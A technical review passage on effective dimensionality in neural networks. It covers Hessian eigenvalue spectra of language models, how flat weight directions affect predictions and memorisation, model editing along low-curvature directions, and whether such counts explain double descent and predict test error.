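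The largest model Granziol and Juarev tested was OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, which they evaluated on Wikipedia text. It had very large negative eigenvalues, so the loss curved steeply downwards in some directions. They take this as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, but they call the plot only indicative because they do not know what data OpenAI trained it on. They also ran just ten Lanczos steps, enough to resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. The measurement shows strong negative curvature at this scale but cannot be used to count flat directions.

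Granziol and Juarev also tested a common shortcut, which treats the Hessian as block-diagonal by ignoring the curvature between weights in different layers. In the thermometer example, the Hessian has 1.01 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2.01 and 0.01, which give a gamma of 1.04 at alpha = 0.1. Without the off-diagonal entries, both eigenvalues become 1.01 and gamma rises to 1.82, because the shortcut treats the data as determining each weight separately when they determine only the sum. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, dropping off-diagonal blocks never lowers gamma.

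The test multiplies the Hessian by a random vector and keeps the part of the product that belongs to one layer. It then repeats this with the vector set to zero outside that layer. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two results would be identical. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 28 layers, the average difference was 94% of the first result, and the cosine similarity was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction.

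Judging by these numbers, a layer's own block supplied about a tenth of the result's squared length, and each of the other 27 layers about a thirtieth. A single off-diagonal block is thus smaller than a diagonal one, but the off-diagonal blocks together supply most of the squared length. This may reconcile the finding with earlier reports of a nearly block-diagonal Hessian in GPT-2 and OPT-125M, which *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) cites.

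A 1.3-billion-weight coding model gave a difference of 121% and a similarity of almost exactly zero, which is harder to interpret. A difference that large means the layer's own contribution was substantial. Because that contribution is one of the terms in the full result, the two should have been at least somewhat similar. Numerical error may be partly responsible.

Meterez and colleagues went much further down the spectrum of a smaller model, with 168 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens of web text. With 1,200 Lanczos steps, they resolved eigenvalues spanning about six orders of magnitude. At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum had a head of roughly 8,000 large eigenvalues, about one for each token in the vocabulary. The eigenvectors of these eigenvalues lay mostly in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The smaller eigenvalues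 formed a power-law tail, in which the i-th largest eigenvalue fell as i^(−0.96) for the Gauss–Newton matrix and i^(−0.65) for the full Hessian.

The tail exponents were the same for batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They also stayed the same when Meterez and colleagues rescaled each weight the way their optimiser, Adam, does during training. The rescaling shifted the whole tail up or down by a constant factor without changing its slope. This result is relevant to Dinh and colleagues' objection, but it covers only one realistic rescaling, not the extreme ones they constructed.

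### What a power law does to the count

Suppose the curvatures follow a power law, h_i = h_1 × i^(−a), so that the curvature equals z at about i = (h_1/z)^(1/a). Directions before this point are mostly determined by the data, and each direction far beyond it adds roughly h_i/z to the count.

If a is greater than 1, the sum of these small contributions stays bounded as the number of weights grows. For large h_1/z, N_eff is then a fixed multiple of (h_1/z)^(1/a), so it scales as z^(−1/a). With a = 2, making z a hundred times smaller raises N_eff tenfold. If a is less than 1, the small contributions add up to about (h_1/z) × k^(1−a)/(1−a), which grows with the number of weights.

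The table takes h_1 = 1000z and assumes that the power law holds for the entire spectrum.

| Exponent a | Directions with curvature above z | N_eff, one million weights | N_eff, 100 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 49 | 49 |
| 0.96 | 1,300 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.65 | 41,000 | 210,000 | 1.6 million |

In the bottom right-hand case, nearly all of the 1.6 million comes from directions that are less than half determined. Each contributes only a small fraction, but there are so many that together they outweigh everything else. Describing N_eff as the number of directions the data determine is therefore misleading in this case. The choice of matrix also matters greatly, since 0.96 and 0.65 come from the same model.

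Papers define the exponent differently, and confusing the definitions can reverse the conclusion. Meterez and colleagues use an exponent that relates an eigenvalue to its rank, like a in the formula above. Papyan instead fitted the density of eigenvalues, the number found near each value, and found that it fell as |h|^(−2.7) for part of the residual spectrum of VGG11. A density exponent s corresponds to a rank exponent of 1/(s − 1), which is 0.59 here, so the count keeps growing with model size. If 2.7 were itself the rank exponent, the count would stop growing.

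It is too early to conclude that N_eff grows with the size of language models. Meterez and colleagues measured only one model size, so they could not tell whether h_1 or the exponent changes with size. They compared tails only between about the 100,000th and the 10 millionth of the 168 million eigenvalues. If the spectrum falls faster beyond that range, the count levels off. The Gauss–Newton exponent is so close to 1 that even a slightly steeper slope would make the sum finite. They also trained without weight decay, so there is no alpha to use for z, and anyone who wants a count has to choose z by hand.

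### Negative eigenvalues

Gamma relies on a Gaussian approximation around a peak of the posterior. At a true minimum of the misfit plus the weight-decay penalty, no eigenvalue h_i of the misfit can be below −alpha. An eigenvalue between −alpha and zero contributes a negative amount to the sum, which is odd for a count, but the formula still gives a number. If h_i is below −alpha, the posterior rises as the weights move away along that direction. The Gaussian approximation would need a negative variance there, so gamma is undefined.

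The formula can still return a plausible-looking number in such cases. In the two-weight example at (0.5, 0.5), the eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25. The sum is −4.3 with alpha = 0.3 and 5.8 with alpha = 0.2, which is more than the number of weights. At alpha = 0.25, the denominator of the second term is zero.

Sagun and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues after training, but these were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that the difference was this large because the data sets were small enough for a network to fit perfectly. In a ResNet-18 trained on the much larger ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues had almost the same total magnitude as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449). In the language model of Meterez and colleagues, after the Adam rescaling, the largest negative eigenvalues matched the positive ones in magnitude at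 a batch size of 64 and far exceeded them at 1,024. The eigenvectors for these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and the proposed explanation is that some hidden units almost never become active.

Anyone who computes a count from such a spectrum has to decide how to treat its negative eigenvalues. In the two-weight example with alpha = 0.25, ignoring the negative eigenvalue gives a count of 0.75, taking its absolute value gives 1.25, and using the Gauss–Newton matrix gives 0.67. Only the Gauss–Newton count corresponds to a proper Gaussian posterior, which is the posterior for the network's linear expansion around its current weights. Meterez and colleagues tested how well such an expansion describes training. The expansion around the checkpoint at 90% of training predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for the rest of the run, but the expansions around the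 checkpoints at 10% and 20% failed almost immediately.

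## What happens to predictions along flat directions, 2020 onwards

A direction is flat if moving the weights along it barely changes the training loss, but the move could still change the network's predictions on new inputs. If those predictions stay the same, the flat directions are redundant and a low effective dimensionality describes a simple function. Otherwise, the training data haven't fully determined the function, and the effective dimensionality doesn't show this.

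### Two theorems for linear models

Maddox and colleagues prove two results for a model that is linear in its weights w, with Gaussian noise of variance σ², a prior of precision α, and more weights (k) than examples (n). The input matrix Φ has one row per example and one column per weight, so the training predictions are Φw.

The first theorem is that the posterior equals the prior in k − n directions. The Hessian of the data misfit is ΦᵀΦ/σ², and Φ has only n rows, so at least k − n of the Hessian's eigenvalues h_i are zero. Along the corresponding eigenvectors, the posterior variance, 1/(h_i + alpha), equals the prior variance, 1/alpha. The misfit is constant along these directions, so the posterior mean also equals the prior mean.

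The second theorem is that moving the weights along these directions leaves every training prediction unchanged. If u is any linear combination of the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, then ΦᵀΦu = 0. Multiplying by uᵀ gives |Φu|² = 0, so Φu = 0 and Φ(w + u) = Φw.

Both results extend to models such as logistic regression, whose output is a fixed function of Φw. For neural networks, Maddox and colleagues give experimental evidence but no proof. They sampled the posterior of a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. As they added data, N_eff rose for the Hessian and fell for the posterior covariance, as it does in the linear model. The experiment doesn't test the number k − n.

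### How a new prediction can move

Neither theorem covers new inputs, and a model with two weights shows why. Suppose it predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and answer 2. With noise variance 1, the misfit is ½(w1 + w2 − 2)². Its Hessian has eigenvalue 2 along the direction that raises both weights equally, and eigenvalue 0 along the flat direction, which raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. The weights (1, 1) and (3, −1) differ only along the flat direction, and both fit the example exactly.

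| New input | Prediction with weights (1, 1) | Prediction with weights (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 2 | 2.4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

The prediction doesn't change for a multiple of the training input. It changes a little for a similar input and a lot for a dissimilar one.

For a network, the same rule holds to first order. A small step in the weights changes a prediction by the dot product of the step with the prediction's gradient, so a step along flat directions changes it only through the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, use the length of that part as a warning score for each new input. They show that adding independent random noise to the weights along every flat direction gives the prediction a standard deviation proportional to the score.

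On four small data sets, the correlation between the score and the disagreement among 20 networks trained from different random seeds ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. So the flat directions around one network give some idea of where other networks trained on the same data would make different predictions.

The score worked less well on photographs of faces. Madras and colleagues trained a network to recognise men using only pictures in which every man wore glasses and no woman did. It misclassified 3% of new pictures that fit this pattern and 98% of those that broke it. The better of two versions of the score ranked a picture that broke the pattern above one that fit it 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the label was "attractive" instead of "male", the same version did slightly worse than chance. A network can therefore be badly wrong on new inputs without this being detectable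 from its nearby flat directions.

*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) extends the linear theorems to a network's linear expansion around its trained weights. If one samples weights only along directions where the Gauss–Newton matrix has zero curvature, the predictions do not vary at the training inputs, but they do vary at any new input whose gradient is not a linear combination of the training gradients. The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* builds on this construction and treats each sample as another function that agrees with the data but may be wrong elsewhere.

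Miani and colleagues tested this on four image data sets. Averaging over the samples left test accuracy the same to three digits on all of them, so moving along these directions changed predictions little on ordinary test images. Predictions on unfamiliar images changed more. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the variance across samples picked out images of Japanese characters with a score of 0.867 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.664 for the network's own confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, the gain was small, from 0.874 to 0.881.

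### Random steps in trained networks

Maddox and colleagues expected that moving the weights of real networks along flat directions would leave predictions on new inputs unchanged as well. They trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points from a two-dimensional spiral called a Swiss roll. The network was small enough for them to compute every eigenvector of its Hessian, and because it had only two inputs, they could plot its decisions across the whole area around the spiral.

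They then moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, in a random direction within the span of the 500 flattest eigenvectors. This did not change the label the classifier gave to any point. A step of only 0.1 within the span of the three steepest eigenvectors substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

They repeated the test with a convolutional network of about 62,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed only the 200 steepest eigenvectors and took random steps in all the remaining directions. More than 99% of both training and test images kept their predicted labels, even as the steps grew.

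Maddox and colleagues conclude that the flat directions contain no additional information about the function, and that low effective dimensionality can be seen as compression. They limit the claim to steps of at most half the length of the weight vector. Much longer steps eventually raise the loss, even along flat directions.

The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence about typical test images, but the general conclusion is stronger than these experiments support. The experiments recorded labels, and a predicted probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing the label. The new inputs also came from the same source as the training data, or from the same small area of the plane.

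The third is that the steps were random. A random step of length 10 in 500 dimensions moves about 10/√500, or 0.45, along any one of them. To first order, a step of the same length along the part of one input's gradient that lies in the flat subspace would change that input's prediction about 22 times as much as a typical random step. With the roughly 61,800 directions of the CIFAR-10 test, the factor is about 250. Random steps can therefore leave nearly all predictions unchanged in a subspace where a chosen step would change some of them greatly.

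### Steps aimed at particular answers

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, tried to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, new answers to 3,000 questions without damaging its other abilities. They first estimated which weight directions were steep for a sample of Wikipedia text. Then they trained the model on the new answers, removing the part of each update that lay along the steep directions and leaving only the part along flatter ones.

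The edit raised the share of questions to which the model gave the desired answer from 2.1% to 80.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, stayed at 69.5%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which did not exclude the steep directions, reached only 46.8% on the new answers and cut the GSM8K score to 50.0%. The edit lowered some other scores, including one on a set of science questions, which fell from 58.0% to 55.0%. Still, changing the weights along flat directions was enough to change thousands of specific answers while the model's general performance stayed about the same.

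*CurvDelta* (2026) changes a model's weights along low-curvature directions to teach it new material or make it unlearn old material. Its bound on the damage to other abilities depends on the remaining curvature and the size of the change, so here too, flat directions protect those abilities only if the weights don't move too far.

### Removing the flat part of a language model

These edits put something new into the flat directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied what training had already stored there. They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose public training text let them look for passages it had memorised.

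Each layer of such a model contains a feed-forward block, whose weight matrices multiply a vector of activations, a, to give a vector of outputs. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model and computed two matrices for each weight matrix W:

- A, the average of aaᵀ, which shows which patterns of input are common and strong
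- G, the average of ggᵀ, which shows which changes in the output affect the loss most

If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then uvᵀ is a possible change to W. Its curvature is the average of (g·u)² × (a·v)². The K-FAC approximation, which Ikram and colleagues also used, replaces this average with the product of the two separate averages, λμ. K-FAC also ignores curvature between different matrices. The block-diagonal tests showed that this is a serious omission in language models.

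W is a weighted sum of the products uvᵀ. Merullo and colleagues sorted these components by their curvature, λμ, kept those with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. For example, if G has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 5 and 1, the four components have curvatures 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first has 76% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three.

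They applied this to two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. To test memorisation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. For famous quotations, they checked the last 8 tokens.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Exact recitation of quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
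| GSM8K, school maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA, with a relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Recitation nearly disappeared, while fact recall and arithmetic got moderately worse. Reasoning from material in the prompt remained mostly intact. The gains at the bottom of the table are small, since 4.8 points on the true/false test is 12 questions out of 250. In one maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

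Merullo and colleagues don't know why the model got worse at arithmetic. It may have memorised particular sums, or it may calculate using precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

This edit is a less pure test of flat directions than the Swiss-roll experiment, because the deleted components held up to 40% of the curvature and setting them to zero is a large step. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the average loss per token rose by about 0.18. The damage was very uneven. Recitation collapsed while logical deduction survived, a difference that the average loss does not show.

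It is also unclear how much of the result depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting the components of the weight matrices with the smallest singular values, which requires no data. After tuning, this cut recitation to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations, about the same as the curvature method. In a smaller model with about 1 billion weights, the curvature method reduced recitation of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value method.

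More direct evidence comes from measuring how strongly text activates different directions. At one layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while the other text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

The advantage of curvature was clearer for images. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. Deleting the flat components in its first and last layers cut the share of these images that the network gave their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share it gave their true label, which it had never been shown, rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Removing these flat directions also improved predictions on new images, raising accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 67.8%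 for the singular-value method.

### Rare examples disappear in the average

Earlier studies had linked memorised examples to high curvature, whereas later work found them in flat directions. Merullo and colleagues reconcile these findings by distinguishing the loss on one example from the average over many. The loss on a memorised example can be very sensitive to certain weight changes, but those changes differ between examples, so their directions look flat in the average. Directions that many examples share stay steep.

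Suppose there are 10,000 training examples. One direction has curvature 1 for every example, and another has curvature 100 for a single example and 0 for the rest. In the averaged loss, the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, so the second direction looks a hundred times flatter. A step of 0.3 along it raises the average loss by only 0.00045 but raises the loss on that one example by 4.5, enough to ruin the prediction.

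The constant determines whether the count includes such a direction. In the summed loss, the two curvatures are 10,000 and 100, and with alpha = 1 both directions are at least 99% determined. MacKay's gamma therefore counts the rare example's direction almost in full. With the averaged loss and z = 1, that direction adds only 0.01 to N_eff. A ranking that keeps only the steepest directions may omit it.

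An average over test examples can also hide changes to a small share of predictions. If more than 99% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images keep their predicted labels, nearly 100 could still change. The language-model results are consistent with this. Merullo and colleagues sorted types of fact by a rough measure of how common they were in training text. The edit hardly affected accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies, among the rarest, fell by 78% of its original value.

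Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the explanation under more controlled conditions. They computed each layer's Fisher information matrix exactly instead of using the K-FAC approximation. For classifiers like theirs, this matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix of the averaged loss. They added 500 images of pure noise, with random labels, to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a network until it classified every training image correctly. Keeping only the 45 steepest directions of the first layer left accuracy on real images near its maximum but cut accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. The last layer showed no such separation between real and noise images.

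They also measured how much each image contributed to the curvature in each direction of the first layer. Real images contributed most of the curvature in the steep directions and noise images most of it in the flat ones, as the explanation predicts. But when they gave wrong labels to 10% of the real images instead, the mislabelled images contributed the same proportion of the curvature in all directions, from steep to flat. That may be because a mislabelled photograph of a dog still has much in common with other photographs of dogs.

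The data used to measure the curvature also mattered. With only correctly labelled images, the steep directions across the whole network favoured the real task over the wrong labels, but this separation broke down when the mislabelled images were included. A direction can thus be flat for one set of examples and steep for another at the same weights.

Flat directions can hold real information as well as memorised noise. Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model in which some inputs carry real information and others only help to fit wrong labels. If an informative input varies too little, its direction mixes with the uninformative ones, and deleting the flat directions removes it too. When few labels were wrong, the model predicted best when it kept every direction.

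## Double descent and the prediction of test error, 2020 onwards

If moving the weights along flat directions hardly affects ordinary test predictions, the number of determined directions might predict test error better than the number of weights. The usual test case is double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows and learns the pattern, rises as it starts to fit noise, then falls again once the model is large enough to fit every training example. The textbook account includes only the first fall and the rise, which form a U-shaped curve. Maddox and colleagues trace the idea of double descent to work on simple networks by Opper and colleagues in 1989. It became widely known in 2019, when Belkin and colleagues demonstrated it in several kinds of model.

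Linear regression shows why test error peaks when the number of weights, k, is close to the number of training examples, n. Suppose n = 200, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the noise has variance 1. When k is larger than n, infinitely many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The test error from fitting noise averages k/(n − k − 1) when k is below n − 1, and n/(k − n − 1) when k is above n + 1.

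| Weights k | Test error due to noise, n = 200 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 190 | 21 |
| 210 | 22 |
| 400 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 |

When k is close to n, the data constrain every combination of weights, but some only barely. As with the two thermometers, a little noise can then produce enormous weights. With 2,000 weights, there are many perfect fits, and the smallest one has moderate weights. Noise harms this model the least of the five, even though it would rank as the most complex by number of weights.

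### A linear model with 200 examples

Maddox and colleagues first tested N_eff on linear regression. They drew 200 target values from a standard Gaussian. Twenty of the features were noisy copies of the target, and the rest were pure noise. As they added features, the test error showed double descent, and in their plot N_eff rose and fell with it.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that N_eff cannot explain double descent in linear regression. Without weight decay, z must go to zero, so every non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian counts as 1 and N_eff equals the Hessian's rank. The rank rises to n and stays there, while the test error continues to fall. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses the same relation between N_eff and the rank when it treats the rank as an upper bound on MacKay's count.

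With z fixed, adding inputs cannot lower N_eff. The non-zero eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the input matrix, are also those of ΦΦᵀ, which has one row and one column per example. Each new input adds to ΦΦᵀ a term with no negative eigenvalues, so none of the eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ can fall. The fall in N_eff in Maddox and colleagues' plot must therefore come from something else, such as a scaling or a z that changes with the number of inputs.

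N_eff can rise while the error falls, even with one training example. If the example has a single input of 0.1, the fitted weight is ten times the answer, so noise of variance 1 in the answer gives the weight a variance of 100. With a second input equal to 1, the smallest weights that fit the example are 0.099 and 0.99 times the answer, and their variances sum to 0.99. On new inputs of variance 1, the error due to noise therefore drops from 100 to 0.99. But the non-zero eigenvalue grows from 0.01 to 1.01, so N_eff at z = 1 rises from 0.01 to 0.50.

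The peak thus comes from directions that the data barely constrain, and N_eff gives these almost no weight. The rank minus N_eff does give them weight, and it typically peaks near k = n. Maddox and colleagues show that this difference is the effective dimensionality of the inverse matrix, with 1/z in place of z.

### Image classifiers of varying width and depth

The argument about adding inputs doesn't apply to neural networks, because their curvature depends on the trained weights. A wider network can end up where the loss is flatter. Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18s of varying width, which are image classifiers with 18 layers, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As width grew, the training loss went to zero and the test loss fell, rose and fell again. N_eff, computed from the training data alone, fell with the test loss during the second descent. The share of misclassified test images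 showed clear double descent only when the researchers corrupted 20% of the training labels.

A second experiment varied both the width and the depth of plain convolutional networks. Networks with the same number of weights could have quite different test losses. Wide, shallow networks overfitted and had a high N_eff, while deeper ones had a lower N_eff and a lower test loss.

The claim applies only to models with low training loss, which for the correlations meant a loss below 0.1. A network whose output doesn't depend on its inputs has a very low N_eff but predicts badly, so N_eff can help choose only between models that already fit the data about equally well.

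Maddox and colleagues also computed only part of the sum. They ran 100 Lanczos steps, kept about 100 leading eigenvalues and argued that the rest would add a negligible amount. Their estimate of N_eff therefore could not exceed about 100, which is also the number of classes. Sagun and colleagues had found roughly one outlying eigenvalue per class, so the measurements may mostly describe these outliers. If the remaining eigenvalues fall as slowly as those Meterez and colleagues later measured in a language model, most of the full sum could lie outside the top 100.

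As a check, they trained networks with at most about 6,000 weights to separate two spirals, and computed every eigenvalue. N_eff and the test loss both showed double descent as depth increased, but neither did as width increased.

The table gives Pearson correlations, which equal 1 when plotting one quantity against the other gives a rising straight line. The generalisation gap is the difference between test and training performance.

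| Experiment and target | N_eff | Log path-norm | Path-norm | PAC-Bayes sharpness | Sharpness scaled by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width, test loss | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.56 | −0.84 | 0.71 |
| Width, test error | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.72 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| Width, gap | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.53 | −0.86 | 0.68 |
| Width and depth, test loss | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.86 | 0.87 |
| Width and depth, test error | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 | −0.79 | 0.92 |
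| Width and depth, gap | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.75 | −0.89 | 0.83 |
| Width with 20% wrong labels, test loss | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Width with 20% wrong labels, test error | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Width with 20% wrong labels, gap | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

N_eff correlates strongly with all three targets, but the logarithm of the path-norm does better in three of the six comparisons without wrong labels and in all three comparisons with wrong labels. To compute the path-norm, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. For the network w2·relu(w1·x), the path-norm is the product of the two weights, so rescaling leaves it unchanged.

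Maddox and colleagues tried the logarithm of the path-norm after the plain version did poorly, and the improvement surprised them. Taking a logarithm preserves order, so both versions rank the networks identically, yet on the first line of the table the plain version scores 0.56 and the logarithmic version 0.94. Much of N_eff's advantage over the plain path-norm could therefore come from the shape of the curve rather than from a better ranking. Maddox and colleagues still prefer N_eff because it can be interpreted in terms of the function, whereas the path-norm depends on the weights alone and is sensitive to which model sizes one compares.

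### Why the sharpness baseline grows with model size

The PAC-Bayes sharpness measure comes from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained convolutional networks. The measure is 1/s², where s is the largest standard deviation of Gaussian noise one can add to every weight before the average training error rises by 0.1, so a network that tolerates little noise gets a high score.

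Noise of standard deviation s in each of k weights has a total length of about s√k. With s = 0.01, the length is 10 for a million weights and 20 for four million. Larger networks therefore tend to tolerate less noise per weight, so their scores rise even if they generalise better.

If the error behaved like a quadratic loss, the noise would raise it by ½s² times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Setting the rise to 0.1 makes the score five times the trace. Millions of tiny eigenvalues can add up to a large trace, but a count restricted to the top 100 eigenvalues leaves them out. This may explain part of the contrast between N_eff and PAC-Bayes sharpness.

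The measure performed well in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but here its correlation with test loss was −0.84. With wrong labels, the correlation became positive, perhaps because of a few narrow networks. The measure's value jumped by three to four orders of magnitude between widths 8 and 12.

### What a correlation across widths can establish

Among networks that fit the training data, test error mostly falls with width, so any quantity that falls with width will correlate with test error. If networks of width 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 had test errors of 45%, 40%, 37%, 35%, 34% and 33.5%, the correlation between error and 1/width would be 0.98, although 1/width contains no information about the data or the trained weights. The width-and-depth experiment is a somewhat harder test, but it varies only those two settings.

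Differences in training loss could also produce the correlation. In a two-class network that gives the right answer probability p, each example's Gauss–Newton curvature is proportional to p(1 − p). The loss is 0.05 at p = 0.95 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so both networks are below the cutoff of 0.1. All else being equal, the second network would have 48 times less curvature. An eigenvalue of 4.75z would fall to 0.1z, and its contribution to N_eff would fall from 0.83 to 0.09. N_eff might therefore fall with width partly because wider networks are more confident on their training examples.

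Jiang and colleagues had warned that most papers proposing a measure test it on only a few models. Such measures have done poorly in larger comparisons. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures under each set of experimental conditions separately instead of averaging over them. For every measure, it found at least one set of conditions in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some were fairly reliable on a data set of house numbers alone, but none was reliable once CIFAR-10 was included.

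The path-norm, the strongest rival in the table, can be sensitive to training settings. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and changed one training setting at a time. With stochastic gradient descent, the path-norm began near 100,000 and fell as they added training data. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. Cutting Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised it to between 100,000 and a million. The test error barely changed. Taking the logarithm would shrink these differences but would not restore the trend. Zhang and Louis recommend checking every new measure for such fragility, which for N_eff would mean varying the optimiser and learning rate as well as the architecture.

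### Counting at the test inputs

Curth and colleagues re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments on models other than neural networks. They argue that the second descent appears there because the experiments switch from one way of adding parameters to another.

- **Decision trees.** A single tree first gets more leaves, each of which predicts the average label of the training examples in it. When it cannot usefully have any more, the experiment adds more trees and averages them.
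- **Boosting.** The model first gets more rounds, each adding a small tree that corrects the errors so far. After that, the experiment averages several boosted models.
- **Random-feature regression.** The inputs are random wave functions of the image's pixels. The first n features each add a direction to fit. Later ones leave the number of fitted directions at n but provide better directions.

Each kind of growth alone gives a U-shaped test error curve or a steady fall. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching between the two earlier, and could make several peaks in the regression by switching back and forth.

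They then replaced the number of parameters with a count based on predictions. All three methods predict with a weighted sum of the n training labels, and the weights s_i(x) depend on the input x:

prediction at x = sum of s_i(x) × y_i

count = n × average over inputs x of [sum of s_i(x)²]

If a prediction averages the labels of the five nearest of 100 examples, each of those labels has a weight of 0.2. The squared weights sum to 0.2, and multiplying by the 100 examples gives a count of 20. Copying the single nearest label gives a count of 100, and averaging all the labels gives 1. For ordinary least squares with fewer model weights than examples, the count at the training inputs is the number of model weights. For ridge regression, it is the sum of the squares of h_i/(h_i + alpha), so a half-determined direction (h_i = alpha) adds 0.25 to the count, compared with 0.5 to gamma.

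The average can run over the training inputs or over new ones, and the two results can differ greatly. For example, ten trees might each give a new input the label of a different training example. A single tree then has a count of n. The average of all ten trees gives each of those labels a weight of 0.1, so its count is n/10. At a training input, however, every tree returns that input's own label, so the count is n for both a single tree and the average of ten.

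The regression with one training example behaves the same way. Adding the second input variable does not change the count at the training point, which is 1, but it lowers the count at new points drawn from a standard Gaussian from 100 to 0.99. The error due to noise also falls.

When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters measured at test inputs, the double descent disappeared and the points fell on U-shaped curves for trees, boosting and random-feature regression. Measuring at training inputs could not have produced this result for the regression, because the effective number of parameters there stays at n, the number of training examples, once the model fits every example.

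The older theory did not predict a second descent because it concerns the error on new measurements at the training inputs. All models that fit the training labels exactly make the same predictions at those inputs, so they have the same error there. Moody's formula predicts this error, as does a ridge-regression result that Maddox and colleagues restate, which gives it as σ²(1 + gamma/n) if the prior is correct.

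The count agrees with test error partly by construction. For fixed weights s_i, it equals n/σ² times the variance in the predictions caused by label noise, and this variance is one component of the squared test error. The count omits bias, the other component that depends on the model, so two models with the same count can have different errors. Computing the count requires test inputs but no test labels, which is a practical advantage. Its main limitation here is that a neural network's predictions are generally not an explicit weighted sum of its training labels. Curth and colleagues leave deep networks as an open question.

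### Other measures under the same name

Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, use the Fisher information matrix divided by its average eigenvalue. The division removes any overall change of scale, though not every rescaling of individual layers. If the matrix hardly varies near the trained weights, and f_i are its eigenvalues after this division, their measure is approximately

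sum of log(1 + κ f_i) / log κ

where κ grows roughly as n/log n. The table compares each direction's contribution with its contribution to N_eff for κ = 1,000 and z = 1/κ.

| Normalised eigenvalue f_i | Contribution to Abbas and colleagues' measure | Contribution to N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A steep direction can therefore count as more than one. If 100 out of 100,000 directions shared all the curvature equally, each would have a normalised eigenvalue of 1,000 and add 2 to the count.

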